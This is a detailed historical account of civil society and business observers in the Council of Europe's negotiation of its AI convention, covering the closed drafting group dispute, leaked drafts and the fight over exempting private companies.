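# Non-state observers in the negotiation of the Council of Europe's AI convention

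## The committee, its observers and their rights, 2019 to 2022

The Framework Convention, the Council of Europe's agreement on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, is the first binding international treaty on AI. The Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) negotiated its text from 2022 to March 2024. Governments decided what went into it, but campaign groups, bar associations, research institutes and technology companies also had seats in the CAI's plenaries (its full meetings), where they could speak but not vote. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a study from the Global Public Policy Institute, Hoxtell (2025) counted 68 such representatives from civil society, academia and industry. Governments and these non-state observers later disagreed about what rights a seat gave the observers, and the rules under which they were admitted help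 explain the dispute.

### The Council of Europe and its treaties

Ten states founded the Council of Europe in 1949 to uphold human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is based in Strasbourg, has 46 members and is separate from the European Union, although all 27 EU countries belong to it. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights. It also produced the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime and Convention 108+ on data protection, which have both been influential well beyond Europe. The organisation's Committee of Ministers made AI a priority in July 2019. Hoxtell recounts that it cited this global reach and the Council's experience of working with civil society, companies and academics.

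The Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, begins the treaty process by setting up a committee of government experts. The ministers give this committee terms of reference, which set its tasks, its deadline and who may attend. The experts negotiate a text, the ministers adopt it, and states then sign and ratify it. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)* traces the last steps for the Framework Convention. The Parliamentary Assembly, made up of national parliamentarians, gave its opinion in April 2024, the ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. It needed five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members.

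### What observers did in the CAHAI

In September 2019, before any treaty negotiations, the ministers created the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) and gave it until the end of 2021 to study whether a legal framework was feasible and what it might contain. Its mandate, the Council of Europe's *Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)* (2019), required it to work "on the basis of broad multi-stakeholder consultations".

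The Council of Europe's factsheet *CAHAI Composition* (April 2021) shows that the committee included the 47 states that then belonged to the organisation (Russia left in March 2022), 26 "internet companies" and 17 organisations from human rights work, civil society and academia. It also included six observer states, nine international organisations and 24 of the Council of Europe's own bodies. Business had more places than campaigners, even allowing for the loose labels. Several of the "companies" are trade associations or technical bodies such as the Internet Society, the telecoms lobby ETNO appears twice, and the International Chamber of Commerce is among the 17.

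The observers also did some of the committee's writing. The CAHAI split its work among three groups:

- The Consultations and Outreach Group took up to 20 government experts, plus any participants and observers that expressed an interest and would contribute "professionally and continuously", according to the Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Consultations and Outreach Group (CAHAI-COG)* (2020).
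- The Policy Development Group worked on guidance for governments. Its co-chairs, Teves and Turbek (2021), in *Progress Report*, describe two sub-groups of members, observers and participants. One prepared a method for assessing the effects of an AI system on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, known as HUDERIA, and the other prepared advice on AI in the public sector.
- The Legal Frameworks Group looked for the elements of a binding treaty. It set up seven sub-groups to "ensure a broad stakeholder approach", as its co-chairs, Valcke and Villa (2021), in *Progress Report*, put it. Their subjects ran from basic principles to "red lines", meaning uses of AI that a treaty might forbid.

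A one-page chart from the Council of Europe (2021) shows how the policy sub-groups drafted. Members sent their ideas to a lead drafter, who wrote a first version of 5 to 15 pages and shared it in an online document for the others to revise. The secretariat then compiled the results for the group's meeting in March 2021. The sub-groups included Access Now, Homo Digitalis, AlgorithmWatch, the International Bar Association and Facebook, alongside officials from Greece, Israel and Russia. The chart labels each such team a "Drafting Group", a name the CAI later used for a body that excluded all five organisations.

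Observers came to treat this as the standard the CAI ought to meet. The comparison is only partly fair, because the CAHAI was writing studies and recommendations, which bound no government. Even in the open phase, the work closest to treaty language was more guarded. In 2021 the secretariat drew up model treaty provisions to help the legal group choose among elements, but the document was confidential, and Valcke and Villa stressed that it was not meant as a basis for negotiation.

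The CAHAI completed a feasibility study in 2020, held a public consultation that drew 260 responses, and finished in December 2021 with *Possible Elements of a Legal Framework on Artificial Intelligence*. According to the legal group's progress report from June 2021, its members were converging on a risk-based approach with independent impact assessments. They wanted general principles, such as human oversight and non-discrimination, to apply to both public and private uses of AI, with further rules for the police, courts, public administration and elections.

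The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which works on laws governing civic organisations and freedoms, recalled in *New Committee on Artificial Intelligence launches negotiations in the Council of Europe* (2022) that civil society groups had already warned that the recommendations fell short. The recommendations still set the agenda. When the CAI's chair, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, presented a first "zero draft" of the treaty in September 2022, he and the secretariat explained that it took up most of the CAHAI's ideas.

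### Votes, seats and papers in the CAI

The CAI took over in January 2022, held its first plenary that April and had until 15 November 2023 to produce a legal instrument. Its terms of reference, the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2021), gave each member state one vote. Everyone else attended without a vote, in one of two categories.

"Participants" included the European Union, international organisations, and states with observer status at the Council of Europe, among them the United States, Canada and Japan. The Conference of International Non-Governmental Organisations (CINGO) was also a participant, with a seat by right because it is the Council of Europe's own civil society body. "Observers" included Israel, the network of national human rights institutions, the partner internet companies and 21 named civil society, professional, academic and business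 bodies carried over from the CAHAI.

In the same document, the ministers asked the CAI, "where relevant", to help give civil society a stronger role and "meaningful participation" in the committee's work. Campaigners later relied heavily on this clause, but the document does not define "meaningful" or guarantee observers a place wherever drafting happens.

The Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2021)3 on intergovernmental committees and subordinate bodies* (2021) sets out the detailed rights of observers in all such committees. Observers received documents on an equal basis with members. They could make proposals, but the committee could put these to a vote only if a member state sponsored them. The Council of Europe covered the expenses of one delegate from each member state, but observers paid their own, which matters to a small charity facing several three-day meetings a year in Strasbourg.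 The meetings were closed to the public.

The observers' lack of a vote limited their influence less than it might seem, because under the resolution an ad hoc committee like the CAI votes only on procedure. On substance it seeks unanimity and, failing that, makes a majority recommendation that records the dissent. An observer's influence therefore depended mostly on having the current draft and being present while governments were still deciding their positions. The United States had no vote either, yet Hoxtell identifies it and the European Commission as the two actors that dominated the negotiations.

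### How a body got in

A body that wanted observer status applied to the Secretary General, and the committee then had to agree unanimously. If it could not, two-thirds of its members could send the case to the Committee of Ministers, which decided by a two-thirds majority. The ministers could also name observers directly in the terms of reference, which is how the 21 observers from the CAHAI kept their status.

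The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) on the September 2022 plenary shows how observers were usually admitted. Fair Trials and the 5Rights Foundation, a children's rights group, each presented to a closed session of the heads of member states' delegations, and the committee admitted both. Four more candidates came to the January 2023 plenary: the consumer federation BEUC, the Swiss digital rights group Digitale Gesellschaft, the equality bodies' network Equinet and the World Federalist Movement. By October all four were on the list of observers, and five new candidates were waiting.

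Hoxtell argues that the need for consensus probably limited the number of civil society and private bodies. It may have discouraged some from applying, but all six candidates from those two meetings were admitted.

### Who the observers were

The table draws on the Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2023) for the January plenary and its *List of Participants* (2023) for the October one.

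| Body | What it does | January 2023 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) | US-based research and advocacy on AI policy | Marc Rotenberg, Merve Hickok | Rotenberg, Hickok, Karine Caunes |
| AlgorithmWatch | Investigates automated decision-making, from Berlin and Zurich | Angela Müller, Matthias Spielkamp, Nikolett Aszódi | Müller, Estelle Pannatier |
| CINGO | Speaks for international NGOs at the Council of Europe | Francesca Fanucci of ECNL, Didier Schretter | Fanucci |
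| Access Now | Campaigns for digital rights worldwide | No one | No one |
| Homo Digitalis | Defends digital rights in Greece | Eleftherios Chelioudakis, Elpida Vamvaka | No one |
| Fair Trials | Campaigns for fair criminal justice | Griff Ferris | Sofia Lyall |
| Global Partners Digital | Promotes human rights in digital policy | Ian Barber | Barber |
| BEUC | Federates Europe's national consumer groups | Ursula Pachl, Frederico Oliveira da Silva (as candidates) | Oliveira da Silva |
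| International Bar Association | Represents lawyers and bar associations worldwide | Anurag Bana and five others | Bana |
| Istanbul Bar Association | Represents Istanbul's lawyers | Selin Çetin and three others | Çetin, Kemal Kumkumoğlu |

Two plenaries out of ten are a small sample, but they show that organisations with a seat did not always attend. Access Now, which had helped draft papers in the CAHAI, sent no one to either meeting, and neither did Human Rights Watch. A fairly small group of people did much of the work, and several of them had been involved for years. Fanucci had represented CINGO in the CAHAI's policy and legal groups, and Homo Digitalis dates its own involvement to 2020.

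Attendance by companies fell faster. Of the 24 companies and associations on the partner list, seven attended in January, with Meta sending three people and Microsoft two. Google and Apple sent no one. By October only IBM and the engineers' association IEEE were left, although the International Chamber of Commerce, which sat with the civil society and professional bodies, came both times. Hoxtell's interviewees said that business representatives had realised early on that the treaty would contain little for them to oppose, so their absence should not be read as weakness.

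European Digital Rights (EDRi), the Brussels network of digital rights groups, does not appear in the CAHAI factsheet, the CAI's terms of reference or the two attendance lists, and it did not sign the observers' joint statements of January or July 2023. It had a link to the talks through member organisations that held their own seats, including Access Now and Homo Digitalis.

### The statement against delay, autumn 2022

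The observers' first open disagreement in the CAI was with the European Union. In 2022 the EU was still negotiating its own AI Act and did not want a treaty that conflicted with it. The European Commission also could not legally negotiate for the EU until the member governments authorised it. At the September plenary the EU delegation explained that, until then, neither the Commission nor the EU states, which made up 27 of the 46 voting members, could take an official position on the zero draft, though they could ask questions.

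The committee then moved its next plenary from November 2022 to January 2023. The official Council of Europe report attributes the delay to "a number of Delegations" that had clashing events and positions to coordinate at home. But CAIDP reproduced a press report that the Commission had "managed to postpone discussions", and Hoxtell's interviews support the view that Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks until they had their mandate.

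AlgorithmWatch replied in *Civil society responds to the Council of Europe Treaty on AI*, endorsed by CAIDP, CINGO, Fair Trials, Global Partners Digital, Homo Digitalis, the Istanbul Bar Association and AlgorithmWatch's Swiss branch. The signatories were "surprised and disappointed" that the EU had in effect suspended its members' participation. They argued that EU states had already backed much of the CAHAI's final report, so there was no reason to start with the preamble and leave the hard provisions for later, as the EU proposed. Campaigners had found that report too weak in the spring but were now defending it. The signatories added that waiting for the AI Act would hold up the 19 members outside the EU, which that law would not protect, and that the OECD and UNESCO had each produced an AI framework in about two years.

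Their more fundamental objection was to "aligning" the treaty with the AI Act. The Act regulates a market, they wrote, while the treaty was to protect fundamental rights, and aligning them would diminish the Council of Europe. They probably overstated the case, since the Commission later carried several of the Act's ideas into the treaty. But they had reason to worry that the EU would set the limits of a text meant for the whole world.

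EU governments gave the Commission its mandate in November 2022, long before the AI Act was finished, which avoided the worst of the delay. By Hoxtell's account, though, negotiations did not begin in earnest until the spring of 2023. The statement also complained that the EU wanted to change how the committee communicated and consulted, and this complaint lasted longer. The signatories defended the existing arrangements, which let observers take part in "the drafting and development" of the treaty. But the CAI had already decided, at the September plenary, to give the drafting to a group made up only of the treaty's potential parties.

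## The closed drafting group and the protest against it, September 2022 to 2023

### A decision, or a proposal?

The CAI's second plenary, held in Strasbourg from 21 to 23 September 2022, was the first at which delegations had a draft treaty. According to the Council of Europe's report of the meeting, the chair, Thomas Schneider, opened the discussion of working methods by insisting on an inclusive approach. Some delegations then asked for a smaller drafting group and wanted to publish a description of the text only after governments had agreed its main elements. Others preferred several parallel working groups, which sceptics thought too hard to coordinate. The report records a decision that one Drafting Group, consisting of potential parties to the treaty, would prepare the text and report to the plenary.

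Eligibility for the drafting group depended on being a "potential party" to the treaty, not on a participant's existing status in the committee. The United States, Canada and Japan could help draft the treaty because they might one day join it, even though they had no vote. The same wording excluded CINGO, which had a seat on the committee by right, along with UNESCO, the OECD and every company and trade association.

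The official report does not name the government that proposed the closed drafting group. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), which attended as a business observer, told its members in *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2023) that the United States had proposed the group in September and that Canada and the United Kingdom had spoken in support. The ICC added that the committee had never formally approved the motion by consensus, although the minutes presented it as approved.

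Euractiv, a news site that covers EU policy, published a similar account in January 2023, which the civil liberties group Statewatch quotes in *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Euractiv reported that the US wanted closed drafting "to avoid countries' positions becoming public", and that the secretariat had recorded the proposal in the minutes "as if the decision had been taken". Its anonymous sources said the US had pressured the secretariat, which wanted an American signature on the treaty.

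The documents only partly support this account. The Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2022) is dated 23 September, the last day of the plenary. It already includes the decision on the Drafting Group and ends with the committee's adoption of the list. If the date and that final item are accurate, delegations approved the wording before the plenary ended. The fuller meeting report is weaker evidence because it dates from 13 January 2023, when the dispute was under way, and the committee amended it before adoption without publishing the amendments.

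However, the ICC's *Second Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2022), a note to members from that October, does not mention a drafting group. The note is short and mostly about the content of the treaty, but the ICC would probably have mentioned a clear decision to exclude it from the drafting. Perhaps the chair took a lack of objections for agreement, while the observers heard only a proposal. The claim about American pressure on the secretariat is harder to assess because it rests on Euractiv's unnamed sources and does not appear in the ICC's account.

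### The January plenary

Six observers wrote to Schneider to object: AlgorithmWatch, CINGO, Homo Digitalis, CAIDP, Fair Trials and the Istanbul Bar Association. They asked the committee to let them into the Drafting Group or, failing that, to let them watch it work. Biometric Update's *NGOs critical of biometrics technology excluded from process*, a summary of the Euractiv article, quotes part of their protest, which accused the Council of Europe of ignoring its own "standards on civil participation in political decision-making".

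Schneider shared the letter with the committee, which debated it at the third plenary, from 11 to 13 January 2023. The observers' representatives now asked mainly for the smaller of their requests, to sit in on drafting sessions without speaking. CINGO's representative pointed to its special status in the Council of Europe. Four member states supported closer observation, according to the Council of Europe's report. The ICC names Slovenia and Austria as sympathetic, and recalls that their comments opened a real discussion about reversing the decision to close the drafting group. Then the UK and the EU suggested keeping the group closed, and the other countries agreed. The Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2023) for that meeting gives the outcome as "Not to revise the aforesaid decision".

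Statewatch wrote that the committee had excluded civil society "at the behest of the USA". The idea may well have come from the USA, but Statewatch's statement leaves out the Europeans who continued to support it. EU countries held a majority of the votes, and according to the ICC, the EU and the UK settled the argument. The EU had also called for changes to the committee's consultation arrangements the previous autumn, so its position should not have surprised the observers.

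The disputed minutes affected which side had to persuade the committee. Schneider told the committee that it had already decided on its working methods, and he invited the voting members to consider whether to revise that decision. The observers' four supporters therefore had to persuade the rest to reopen it. If the committee had treated the September text as a proposal, the governments in favour of closure would have had to win agreement for it.

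### What the chair offered instead

Schneider replied to the observers that involving outside groups was part of how the Council of Europe made treaties, but did not mean that every step and discussion was open to everyone. He described the CAHAI, which had involved outside groups extensively, as the first stage of a single process. He added that the revised zero draft incorporated comments observers had made before and during the September plenary.

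For the negotiation itself he and the secretariat proposed a routine:

1. The plenary meets before each drafting session. Anyone present, observers included, can comment and propose wording.
2. The Drafting Group then meets without the observers and revises the text.
3. Within a few days, everyone in the plenary receives the new text, with reasons for the changes.
4. Everyone can send further comments and wording until the next plenary, and can raise them again there.
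5. The plenary discusses the text, and the Drafting Group takes it up again in its next session.

The committee endorsed this. Observers would receive every draft with an explanation, a more generous arrangement than some press coverage suggested. Biometric Update, for instance, reported that the organisations would not see the final text before the plenary adopted it. But observers would not learn which government had asked for a change, what it had offered in return, or which of their own proposals had found a sponsor and then lost. Lobbyists who learn of a result a few days later have to persuade governments to undo a compromise, when they could have spoken to a wavering delegation the same evening had they known about it.

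The same rule applied to business observers, so Meta and Microsoft had no more right to enter the drafting sessions than AlgorithmWatch did. Biometric Update nonetheless presented the affair as the exclusion of groups critical of facial recognition. The ICC reported the outcome to its members neutrally, then turned to the risk assessment method and the EU's AI Act, which worried companies more.

### The public case against closure

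The day after the CAHAI's last session, AlgorithmWatch, CINGO, Global Partners Digital and Homo Digitalis had already asked for an open procedure in the treaty talks, in AlgorithmWatch's *Joint Statement on the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)*. After their defeat in January, campaigners complained publicly, some more mildly than others. A statement of 17 January, reproduced in CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), expressed concern about the exclusion, noted more than two years of constructive work and promised further comments on the draft.

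A week later, Merve Hickok, Marc Rotenberg and Karine Caunes of CAIDP were much sharper in Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023). They argued that the Council of Europe demanded transparency from the users of AI but was now negotiating in secret, "at the urging of non-Member States". They argued on three grounds that this broke with the Council's own standards.

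Two of the grounds were weak, because the committee's terms of reference did not guarantee observers a place in the drafting and the CAHAI had not been negotiating a treaty. The third was stronger. The protesters compared the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime of 2001 with the modernised data protection convention, Convention 108+. They wrote that governments had drafted the Budapest Convention behind closed doors because it dealt with police cooperation soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Civil society, they wrote, had been "welcome at the table" for Convention 108+, which updated fundamental rights for the digital age. They argued that a human rights treaty on AI should follow the model of Convention 108+, and that the Council of Europe had instead picked that of the Budapest Convention.

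They were wrong about the history of the Budapest Convention, since government experts had worked on it from 1997 and finished the draft before the attacks. But Convention 108+ counts against Schneider's appeal to "long-established practices of intergovernmental cooperation", because it came from the same organisation and covered a related subject. The governments could best have answered that Convention 108+ revised a treaty among states that had already joined. The CAI was trying to attract new states, above all the United States, and a country that has not committed itself can threaten to leave. But this argument is about bargaining power and does not show that closed drafting was the Council of Europe's normal practice.

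Hickok, Rotenberg and Caunes also complained that the overlap with the EU's AI Act led governments to send officials from economic ministries instead of human rights specialists. The attendance list for September 2022, which the Council of Europe attached to its decisions, shows a more mixed group. Ireland sent four officials from its enterprise department and Austria two from its ministry for digital and economic affairs. Germany, Denmark, Norway and Portugal sent people from their justice ministries.

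On 28 January, International Data Protection Day, seven observers published a joint letter to the committee, Access Now's *Civil Society Statement on the Council of Europe Convention on AI* (2023). Access Now, BEUC and Global Partners Digital signed it, although Schneider had not listed them among the signatories of the earlier letter; Fair Trials and the Istanbul Bar Association did not sign. The signatories no longer asked for a place in the Drafting Group. They described themselves as observers "that are not part of the drafting group" and made eleven requests about the content of the treaty, including coverage of private companies and national security, and mandatory impact assessments that the public could read. They returned to procedure only near the end, where they cited a judgment that week from the EU's Court of Justice on the transparency of committee meetings, but acknowledged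 that it did not bind the Council of Europe.

### Leaks and a higher classification

The week after the Euractiv article, Statewatch published the zero draft, the draft risk assessment method and a compilation of comments submitted in early September 2022 by governments, Council of Europe committees, companies and campaign groups. The comments showed why some governments might prefer privacy. The UK had sent "initial official-level views", written while the country was between administrations. Unlike several other delegations, it did not ask for the treaty to cover the private sector. Switzerland, Schneider's country, had asked the committee to make the draft public.

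Schneider opened the fourth plenary, on 1 February, by condemning recent breaches of confidentiality, including references to the positions of particular delegations. He did not name Euractiv or Statewatch, but both fit the description. According to the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2023) for that meeting, he argued that confidentiality was not meant to curtail transparency, and that delegates in international negotiations had to be able to take positions "without being quoted in public". He reminded everyone of the Council of Europe's rules for committees and announced that the secretariat had raised the classification of documents from "restricted" to "confidential".

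The argument from candour is serious, because governments try out concessions in drafting sessions that they would not want to read about in the press. An observer who has promised to sit silently can still talk to a journalist afterwards, so the request for passive attendance did not meet the objection. But the committee already trusted observers to hear governments state their positions in the plenary, under the same duty of confidentiality as officials. No one publicly established who was responsible for the leaks, either. Every participant in the September plenary had received the zero draft, so the source could have been a campaigner, a company or a civil servant.

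Officials told Hoxtell that they had supported a states-only group partly because positions were leaking. The breaches that Schneider complained about came in January 2023, months after the September decision. Some leaks may have come earlier, but the January ones can only explain why governments kept the group closed. They also made it much harder for sympathetic delegations to argue for opening it.

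The new classification also affected observers outside the drafting sessions. Many of them represent members, and the ICC had told its own in January that it would share the treaty text with them as it developed and decide with them where to intervene. Hoxtell found that classified documents from the Drafting Group restricted such consultation, so representatives had to comment without consulting the people they represented. In the agenda for the April plenary, the Council of Europe marked the group's new versions of the preamble and the chapter on follow-up as confidential.

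At the same February meeting, though, the committee told the secretariat to publish the revised zero draft, with a warning that it was the work of the chair and secretariat and did not reflect the final outcome. A consolidated draft became public in July 2023, but the versions that governments negotiated in between stayed inside the committee.

### The routine in practice

For the first few months the committee kept fairly closely to Schneider's routine, as in its work on the preamble. At the February plenary, delegations proposed referring to more human rights treaties and mentioning beneficial uses of AI. The Council of Europe reported that the Drafting Group rewrote the text during the same three-day meeting. The secretariat had instructions to send the result to the plenary with explanatory remarks. In April the plenary negotiated the new version and discussed adding references to children's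 rights, gender equality and accountability. According to the Council of Europe's April report, the Drafting Group then revised the text again.

How long observers had to respond depended on the meeting schedule. The table shows the time between the end of each drafting session and the start of the next plenary session. Observers had less time than this because the secretariat first had to send out the text.

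| Text under revision | End of drafting session | Next plenary session | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final clauses | 13 January 2023 | 1 February | 19 |
| Preamble and follow-up chapter | 3 February | 19 April | 75 |
| Chapters I, IV and V | 21 April | 31 May | 40 |
| Chapters I to VI | 2 June | 24 October | 144 |
| Chapters I to VIII | 6 December | 7 December | 1 |

Hoxtell's interviewees complained that they had little time to comment meaningfully. The dates support this for January and December, but much less for the spring. Organisations then had several weeks, enough to produce a considered reply even if confidentiality kept them from consulting their members. Campaigners also told Hoxtell that they often repeated their written comments aloud in the plenary to make sure someone acknowledged them.

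From April 2023, observers also had to travel to Strasbourg to speak, because the committee met in person and offered only a passive video stream to those who stayed away. Groups that could not pay for the journey could only listen. A year earlier, when the talks were hybrid, five observers had warned in a joint statement published by AlgorithmWatch (2022) of a power imbalance against groups that could not attend in person.

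A bigger departure from the routine came in June, when the sixth plenary instructed the secretariat to organise a series of informal Drafting Group meetings until December to look for solutions to outstanding issues, according to the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2023) for that plenary. Participants and observers outside the group could send written comments on those issues, and the results would go to the plenary. Schneider had proposed in January that a plenary should come before and after every drafting meeting. But the group met on 12 July and again on 6 and 7 September, with no plenary between 2 June and 24 October, according to the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2023) for October. The secretariat planned another informal meeting online for 14 November, and possibly one more on 22 November.

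On 4 July, eleven observers protested against their exclusion from both the formal and informal meetings of the group, in a joint statement published by Digitale Gesellschaft (2023). The complaint was more pressing than it had been in January because the early drafting sessions had dealt with matters such as how many signatures would bring the treaty into force, while the informal meetings were for questions that governments had failed to settle in the full committee.

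By December the order of business had been reversed, and the Drafting Group met before the plenary. The Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2023) for the eighth plenary records that the group worked through all eight chapters on the 5th and 6th, and that the secretariat distributed the revised text for discussion in plenary on the 7th and 8th. Observers had almost no time to prepare a response to a new version of the whole treaty. The secretariat also announced two more plenaries for early 2024, with informal drafting meetings between them.

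Governments defended the closed group on grounds of speed. Officials told Hoxtell that a states-only group was necessary to move the negotiations along, and the committee had a deadline of November 2023. In April 2023, however, delegations already doubted that they could finish the text by September, as the timetable required, and many wanted a second reading. Even with the closed group, they did not finish until March 2024, although an open group might have taken longer, and some of the delay came from the months the EU spent waiting for its mandate. The observers could hardly dismiss the argument for speed, because they had told the EU in the autumn of 2022 that the treaty could not wait.

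## The campaign against exempting private companies, 2023 to March 2024

Governments argued longest over whether the treaty should cover private companies as well as public authorities. Global Partners Digital (2024) called scope the most contentious issue of the negotiations. Its account of the states' positions relied on leaks and press commentary, because governments did much of their bargaining in the closed Drafting Group.

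### How the two models differ

Under an opt-in model, the treaty covers private companies only if a state chooses to include them, while under an opt-out model it covers them unless a state exempts them.

Suppose a software firm sells a supermarket chain a tool that ranks job applicants, and the tool marks down older people. The state where this happens has joined the treaty but has made no declaration about companies. Under the opt-in model, the treaty would not require the state to do anything about the tool, though a rejected applicant might still have a claim under national discrimination law. Under the opt-out model, the state would have to make sure that someone assessed the tool's risks and that applicants could learn of its role and contest the result. If a city council used the same tool to hire its own staff, the treaty would apply under either model.

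A government that did not want to regulate its companies could therefore avoid doing so under either model. The opt-out model would only require it to announce the exemption, which is awkward for a state joining a human rights treaty. The default matters more for governments with no strong view, which may never make a declaration.

### The American proposal

The United States presented its opt-in clause at the sixth plenary, which ended on 2 June 2023. Under the text quoted in Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (2023), the convention would cover AI that a state, or someone acting on its behalf, designed, developed or used. On joining or later, the state could "declare the extent to which this Convention shall apply within its jurisdiction" to other AI. Euractiv reported that the UK, Canada and Israel supported the American effort to limit the treaty to public bodies. Hoxtell lists the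 backers as Canada, Japan and the UK. Only the UK, of all the countries named, had a vote.

The United States wanted the exemption mainly for domestic reasons. Hoxtell's interviewees recalled that the US had made clear from the beginning that it could accept binding rules only for public uses of AI, including use by contractors working for public agencies. Congress had not decided how to regulate AI companies, and President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI applied largely to federal agencies. American negotiators did not want to get ahead of Congress.

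This was a good reason for the US not to accept duties concerning its own companies, but it does not explain why exemption had to be the default for every other state. An opt-out clause would have left the US just as free to refuse those duties. Euractiv pointed out that treaties normally let states declare what they are opting out of, and that an opt-in would spare the US government public embarrassment. Hoxtell likewise concludes that the eventual solution let the US avoid openly exempting companies from a human rights treaty.

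Euractiv also reported that the secretariat had so far indulged the American idea in order to attract more signatories. One anonymous source suggested that the Council of Europe hoped Washington would pay for outreach on the treaty, as it did for the Budapest Convention. The next draft, which Schneider, the chair, wrote with the secretariat's help, does not fit that account well, because its article on scope made no distinction between public and private AI.

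### Why the Commission wanted companies in

The European Commission argued that AI could harm human rights whether a ministry or a business used it. According to Digital Watch's *EU challenges US-led bid to exclude private sector*, a summary of press reports from January 2024, the Commission held that automatically exempting companies would weaken safeguards and conflict with international law. It also wanted the treaty to match the EU's AI Act, which binds both public bodies and companies, and was reluctant to go further than the Act unless doing so strengthened human rights protection.

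EU officials knew that complying with the AI Act would satisfy the treaty, so covering companies would have placed few additional duties on businesses in the EU. The AI Act also meant that the EU could give way without weakening its own rules, and several of its governments were willing to. *EU data watchdog expresses concerns over Council of Europe's AI treaty*, published by CADE, a project that supports civil society in digital policy, lists Germany, France, Spain, Czechia, Estonia, Ireland and Hungary as favouring a limited scope so that more countries would join. The Commission negotiated for all 27 EU members, but the Americans could see that many of them cared more about getting the United States to sign than about covering companies.

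### The eight demands of July 2023

When eleven observers protested against the closed drafting meetings on 4 July 2023, they also made eight demands about the treaty itself, in Digitale Gesellschaft's *Negotiations of Council of Europe [Framework] Convention on AI* (2023):

1. A binding treaty with a broad definition of AI, covering public and private systems alike, with no exemption for national defence or national security.
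2. Established rights written as rights, because governments could treat mere "principles" as guidelines.
3. Priority for international human rights law over national law.
4. Compulsory assessments of the impact on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, for AI that public bodies deploy and for other high-risk systems.
5. Public access to those assessments through a compulsory register.
6. Clear criteria for banning unacceptable systems.
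7. Effective remedies and procedural rights, without restrictions.
8. Independent oversight, nationally and at the Council of Europe, with enough money and staff and a role for civil society.

Only the first demand dealt directly with exempting companies, but the exemption affected most of the others. A right to a remedy would not help the supermarket's rejected applicant if the treaty did not apply to the supermarket. The observers also wanted different rules for public bodies and companies. In the fourth and fifth demands, they asked for assessments of all AI deployed by public bodies, but only of high-risk private systems.

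The signatories argued that limits on scope would breach the committee's mandate. The Committee of Ministers had asked for a "transversal" instrument, meaning one that cuts across sectors, and the CAHAI had recommended general principles for public and private AI. This reading was reasonable, but CAIDP records that in June 2022 the ministers had also asked for a text that was "conducive to innovation" and open to non-member states. A government could cite those instructions in favour of flexibility.

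Three days later the committee published the chair's new text, the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It met much of the observers' first demand by covering any AI system that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, whoever ran it, and by defining AI broadly as "any algorithmic system" of certain kinds. But an asterisk marked both articles as the chair's proposals, which the committee had not yet discussed.

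### Three options in December

By the end of the second reading, governments had replaced the chair's single text on scope with three options. The Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated 18 December, sets them out without naming their sponsors. The table compares the options with the earlier proposals and shows how each would apply to the supermarket's hiring tool.

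| Text | Duty concerning private companies | The hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| US proposal, mid-2023 | None, unless the state declares otherwise | Outside the treaty |
| Chair's draft, July 2023 | Same as for public bodies | Inside |
| Option A, December 2023 | Same as for public bodies | Inside |
| Option B, December 2023 | Take "appropriate steps for the realisation" of the treaty | The state chooses the steps |
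| Option C, December 2023 | Inside the scope, but the state addresses risks "progressively" | Inside, with no deadline for action |

The text no longer included the pure American opt-in, and even Option B, the weakest of the three options, gave states some duty concerning companies. But the phrase "appropriate steps" was so vague that the observers had reason to fear a government could satisfy the clause by publishing advice.

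### The letters to Washington and Ottawa

Campaigners also looked for support in the countries that wanted the exemption. On 23 October 2023, the day before a plenary opened, seven Democratic members of the US House of Representatives wrote to Secretary of State Antony Blinken. They asked the US delegation to support a treaty covering both public and private AI, and to let civil society participate fully. They reminded Blinken that the Biden administration had called AI companies' voluntary promises a first step towards binding obligations. This addressed part of the American argument, because the administration had already said it wanted new laws, but it did not give negotiators the power to promise them.

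Canadian organisations and experts made a similar appeal to their own government. As CADE's *Canadian civil society and experts rally against private sector carve-outs* recounts, they asked it to instruct its delegation to oppose any exemption for private companies. They gave several reasons:

- An exemption would violate the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms and the principle that the same rules apply to all.
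- Canada was considering Bill C-27, on consumer privacy and AI, and its position in Strasbourg called its commitments at home into question.
- Canada had championed fairness and accountability in the Global Partnership on AI, an international initiative.
- A dispute with the EU could endanger the arrangements that let companies transfer personal data from Europe to Canada.

The Charter argument was weak, since the Charter restrains governments, not private businesses. The argument from Bill C-27 was better, because Canada could not easily claim that regulating companies was politically impossible while its parliament was considering a law on the subject.

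### The open letters of January and March 2024

The ninth plenary, from 23 to 26 January 2024, ended in stalemate. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), the US, Canada, Israel, Japan and the UK threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies, while the EU pressed for an opt-out.

Two open letters appeared around that meeting. On 23 January, CAIDP asked for support for a citizens' declaration on the talks. CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* reports that hundreds of AI experts signed a CAIDP letter that month urging negotiators not "to abdicate our rights". AlgorithmWatch and more than 30 other organisations published their own letter in the week of the plenary. AlgorithmWatch's *Europe's Approach to AI regulation* says the letter called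 on the negotiating states not to let technology companies go unchecked.

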